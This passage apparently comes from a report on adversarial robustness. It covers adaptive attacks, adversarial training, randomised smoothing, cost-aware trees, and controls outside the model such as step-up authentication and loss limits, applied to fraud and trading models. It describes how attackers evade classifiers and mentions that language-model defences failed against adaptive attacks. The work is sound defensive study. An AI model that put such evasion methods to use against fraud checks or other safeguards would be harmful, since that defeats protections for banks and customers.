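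Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has gone wrong. One sign is that one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, or black-box attacks beat white-box ones. Another is that random guessing finds harmful inputs that a gradient attack misses. A test is also suspect if larger changes to the input don't fool the model more often, or if changes of unlimited size don't always fool it. By these standards, two of the financial results look doubtful, namely the 56% plateau in Fok and colleagues' fraud tests and the weak direct attack on Goldblum and colleagues' LSTM.

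Researchers now expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues also calls for several different kinds of attack and for evidence that each one ran until it stopped improving. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke many defences even though their designers had tried to test them adaptively. Work on language-model defences in 2025 similarly found that most failed once attackers adapted to them.

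Adaptive tests are slow, and each defence needs its own, which makes comparisons difficult. AutoAttack is a standard substitute that combines four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, can expose some cases of gradient masking because it works without them. RobustBench, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts because some would score well on a standard test without being robust.

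### Training on the attacker's best moves

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training picks the weights that make it small after an attacker has done their worst:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the weights. The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this report, and the outer part is the defender's response.

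In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) solved the two parts in turn. For each batch of training images, the program starts from a random change within the limit and takes several steps that raise the loss, returning any pixel that exceeds the limit to within it. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The program has to recalculate the attack for every batch because the new weights have different weaknesses.

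This works only if the inner search finds changes that are nearly the worst possible. To check, the researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The attacks ended in many different places, but their final losses were very similar. Attacks that follow gradients are therefore unlikely to find a much worse change, though one could still exist.

For a linear model, no search is necessary. In the two-feature example, a fraudster who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.3. The bank can therefore still catch every fraud it would have caught before the change by blocking any payment that scores above −0.3 instead of above zero. Even a fraudster who knows all of this can't get through without making a larger change. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, since the bank now also blocks honest payments that score between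 −0.3 and zero.

Defending neural networks has a similar drawback. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures it by comparing each of 186 models from RobustBench with undefended models, which papers on robustness rarely do. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model in each collection and the average loss from the defence across all the models.

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Best model, no attack | Best model, AutoAttack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
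|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each defended model with an undefended one of the same architecture or, for about half the models, a related one. If we count only exact matches, accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by 14 points. A firm that could use any undefended model gives up more accuracy by using a defended one, because the best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

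Adversarial training also takes far more computation. The usual version calculates ten attack steps for each training step, which multiplies the computation by nine, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model, which kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, trained on 300 million artificial images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. Zimmer and Karame still describe adversarial training as the gold standard among defences applied during training.

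The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. A network that has learned to resist small changes to every pixel may do poorly against a large change to a few pixels. A good score under AutoAttack shows only that its four attacks failed to find more mistakes.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

A certified defence replaces that kind of evidence with a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. The simplest case is a linear model, where the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The fraudulent payment in the two-feature example scores 0.3, and the weight vector (2, −1) has length √5, or about 2.24. No change with a length below 0.3/2.24, or about 0.13, can get that payment through.

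Randomised smoothing provides a similar guarantee for any model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the input, add random noise to each one, run the model on all of them and return the commonest answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the commonest answer with probability p, and p is more than a half, that answer can't change for any δ whose total length is below

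R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that an attacker moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud, so many of the new copies are ones that the model could have received anyway. The proof asks which model, out of all those that answer "fraud" on 90% of the old cloud, would do so least often on the new one. The worst case turns out to be a model with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and it still answers "fraud" with probability

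Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A change of length 0.32 can therefore lower the 90% no further than 74%. The change must have a length of at least 0.64 to lower it to 50%, where the majority can flip.

The proof still holds when the attacker knows the model, because the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "assumes nothing about f", the model. An attacker who steals the weights learns which model the firm uses, but the bound holds for every model. The noise, however, must stay unpredictable. An attacker who knew in advance which random numbers the firm would add could look for an input whose noisy copies would fool the model. The firm can draw new numbers for every input, so this secret is very easy to replace.

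In practice the firm doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it. If 900 of 1,000 copies give the same answer, the firm can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 agree, it can certify a radius of only about 1.23. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies, and the model has to run once for each.

The guarantee is also modest on large photographs. These are the 2019 results for ImageNet, with colour values on a scale of 0 to 1:

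| Certified length of change | Images both correct and certified | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, alters each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. AutoAttack can alter each value by up to four steps on the same photographs. More noise certifies a larger change but also destroys more of the picture, so accuracy falls as the radius grows.

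### From photographs to payment records

Total length is a reasonable measure for photographs, where all the pixels use the same scale and a small change to any of them is hard to see. For payments it can be badly wrong. A certified radius of 0.64 doesn't cover a cut in the rescaled amount from 1.2 to 0.5, which a fraudster can make just by buying something cheaper. It does cover small changes to the age of the account, which the fraudster can't change at all. And adding 0.3 to a merchant category makes no sense.

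*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing doesn't require bell-curve noise, or even numerical features. Suppose a payment record has 30 fields, and the bank scores many copies of it, each showing five random fields and hiding the rest. A fraudster who changes one field can affect only the one in six copies that show it. Changing two fields affects 31% of the copies, and changing three affects 43%. If 90% of the copies originally said "fraud", at least 59% still do after any two changes, however large. After three, the share could be as low as 47%.

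This guarantee counts the fields an attacker changes, which suits a record better than measuring the length of the change. But someone with a stolen card can freely choose at least three fields, namely the merchant, the amount and the time. One purchase can also change several fields at once, such as the amount and the day's total spending. A model that can use only five fields at a time will probably be less accurate.

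### Making evasion expensive

A monotonic model can block one whole type of move. Its designer fixes the direction of certain features in advance, so that increasing them can never lower the fraud score:

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) whenever δ only adds to those features

Rashid and Such's query attack copied features from harmless programs into malware until the detector classified it as harmless. If adding a feature could never make a program look safer, that attack would fail even for someone who had the detector's source code. A bank could apply the same rule to extra purchases, which Fursov and colleagues added to change a model's predictions about bank customers. The attacker could still remove suspicious features if the program or payment works without them.

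The rule discards evidence of innocence. In the two-feature example, earlier payments to the same recipient rightly lower the score, and a bank that ignored them would block more honest customers. The bank could instead count only payments more than 90 days old. A fraudster could still build up that history, but would have to wait three months, and the cardholder might notice the payments in the meantime.

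A designer can allow for such costs directly. For a linear score, if changing feature j by one unit costs the fraudster cⱼ, the cheapest way to bring a score of s down to zero costs

s × the smallest value of cⱼ/|wⱼ|

among the features that the fraudster can change. Suppose that lowering the amount by one unit costs $100 in lost proceeds, and that one unit of payment history costs $20 in small transfers. The weights are 2 and −1, so a payment that scores 0.3 needs $15 of changes to the amount or $6 of transfers. The fraudster will choose the transfers. If the bank cuts the weight on payment history to −0.4, a payment with the same score costs $15 to disguise either way. Cutting it further gains nothing, because the fraudster would just lower the amount instead. Björkegren and colleagues reduced the weight on text messages for the same reason.

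Fraud and credit models often use decision trees, which need a different method because they have no useful gradient. Training builds a tree by trying many yes-or-no questions and keeping the one that best separates the examples. A cost-aware version scores each question as if attackers had already moved across the dividing line wherever they could easily do so. Suppose asking about the amount catches 90 of 100 frauds, but 60 of those could easily slip under the limit. Asking about the age of the account catches only 70, but none of those attackers can change the account's age. If both questions cause the same number of false alarms, ordinary training picks the amount and cost-aware training picks the account's age.

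*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) tested cost-aware training on four datasets. Against the strongest white-box attack, its gradient-boosted trees were 1.25 times as robust as those trained with the best earlier robust method, and its random forests were 1.7 times as robust. In Twitter spam detection, one of its best models raised robustness against an adaptive attacker by a factor of 10.6.

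The 10.6-fold increase in cost is large, but the amount of money it adds depends on the original cost. If disguising a spam message originally cost ten cents, it would now cost about a dollar. The method also depends on how well the designer estimates the cost of each change, and criminals may find a cheaper way to make one. These results concern spam and other security tasks, so a bank would have to repeat the test on its own payments. Retraining on altered data worked poorly for Nehemya and colleagues' price models.

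### Controls outside the model

A bank can use step-up authentication so that the fraud model doesn't make the final decision alone. The customer must give further proof of identity, such as approval in the bank's app, before a risky payment goes through. An attacker who has stolen a card number and the complete model still can't approve the payment without the cardholder's phone. Other controls limit the damage after the model makes a mistake.

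| Control | What it stops when the attacker knows the model | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up authentication | Payments by someone without the second credential | Payments that a tricked customer approves |
| Transaction and position limits | Losses above the limit | Small losses on many accounts |
| Delayed settlement | Fraud that somebody notices during the delay | Fraud that nobody notices in time |
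| Human review | Cases that look wrong to a person | Plausible cases and those nobody reviews |
| Independent data sources | False data in a single source | False data in several sources, or in one that the others copy |

The trigger for a control matters as much as the control itself. If the bank asks for extra proof only when the fraud score is high, a fraudster who knows the model can avoid the request by keeping the score low. A rule that asks for proof on every first payment to a new recipient doesn't have this weakness, because it ignores the score. Random checks don't have it either. If reviewers look at a random 1% of approved payments, a ring that makes 300 fraudulent payments has about a 95% chance of having at least one reviewed.

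Retrying helps a fraudster when the bank switches between models at random, but when the bank reviews payments at random, each retry is another chance of getting caught. Knowing that the bank reviews 1% of payments doesn't help the fraudster, as long as they can't predict which ones. But a carefully disguised payment may still look normal to the reviewers.

Limits on position size and daily losses can protect a trading firm more than any improvement to its model. Suppose an attacker can make the model buy at will, and each forced trade loses 0.5% of its value. With a position limit of $1 million, each trade loses up to $5,000, so 100 such trades a day would cost the firm up to $500,000. If the firm also stops trading after losing $20,000 in a day, the attacker gets only four trades of that size. The loss limit works even if nobody understands how the attacker fooled the model, but it can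 also stop the firm from trading on an ordinary bad day when nobody is attacking.

Delayed settlement works the same way for payments. A bank that holds a large transfer for a day gives the customer time to report it, and the fraudster can't shorten the delay by knowing the model's weights. Shops that hand over goods at the time of payment don't get this protection. Independent data helps before the model makes its decision. A lender can get an applicant's income from payroll records instead of the application form, and a trading agent can wait for a second source before it acts on news. The attacker then has to falsify the payroll records or both news sources, whatever they know about the model.

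### Where secrecy still helps

Secrecy still helps models with these defences. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks, so hiding its weights added about 18 points at the time. Newer transfer attacks might narrow the gap. The 46% is the figure to plan with, because the other 18 points last only until the weights leak. In Fenaux and colleagues' game, hiding only whether a model has a defence made a difference of about a point at most.

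Secrecy also helps more when other defences are working. Suppose that finding out how a bank's model behaves costs a fraudster $50,000, and that each attempted payment uses a stolen card that costs $20. If 90% of payments altered to fool the model succeed and each brings in $500, the fraudster makes $430 per attempt on average and recovers the $50,000 after 117 attempts. Now suppose that the bank caps such payments at $100 and that step-up authentication stops 70% of those that fool the model. The average profit falls to $7, and recovering the $50,000 takes more than 7,000 attempts. Query monitoring could make that harder still, since the fraudster would be sending many related payments.

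The bank should therefore keep its weights and thresholds confidential, but set its limits as if a fraudster already had both. The secrets it relies on should be easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs required. Passwords, signing keys and random draws are much easier to replace than weights.

### Is a robust model worth the lost accuracy?

A robust model may not be worth using if attacks are rare, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and protects only partly against attack. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a standard undefended model as 94.8% accurate on ordinary inputs and 0% accurate under AutoAttack. The best defended model in Bunzel's comparison has accuracies of 93.6% and 75.3%. By the earlier formula for total errors, the defended model makes fewer mistakes only if attacks make up more than about 1.5% of all inputs. If the firm could instead use a model that is 99.5% accurate on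 ordinary inputs but also falls to 0% under attack, the threshold rises to about 7%.

Calculated attacks on a bank are probably much rarer than that. If one payment in 1,000 were such an attack, and the same figures applied, a missed fraud would have to cost about 16 to 78 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment for the defended model to pay for itself. That is possible for large transfers but unlikely for small purchases. A bank could use the defended model only for large sums, or start with limits and costly features, which may reduce the model's accuracy less.

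The critic is also right that robust models can still be fooled. Attackers with full knowledge of the best CIFAR-10 model fool it on about 20% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Awad and colleagues lowered the accuracy of their defended models to 13% using only attacks transferred from other models, although the changes were much larger than those the models had trained on. More computation won't bring models up to human performance soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that doing so on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

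Part of that gap comes from the test itself. In a small study, people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some images so much that their original labels no longer fitted. The predicted ceiling for neural networks is also about 90%, but today's models are still well below it.

A firm can plan around a failure rate that stays stable. Mądry and colleagues published their method in 2017 and invited others to attack their networks. A CIFAR-10 network trained by that method kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, and RobustBench later measured 44% under AutoAttack. By contrast, the accuracy of the image-cleaning network that Uesato and colleagues tested fell from 75% to 0%, so a bank that had set its payment limits for a 25% failure rate would have set them wrongly.
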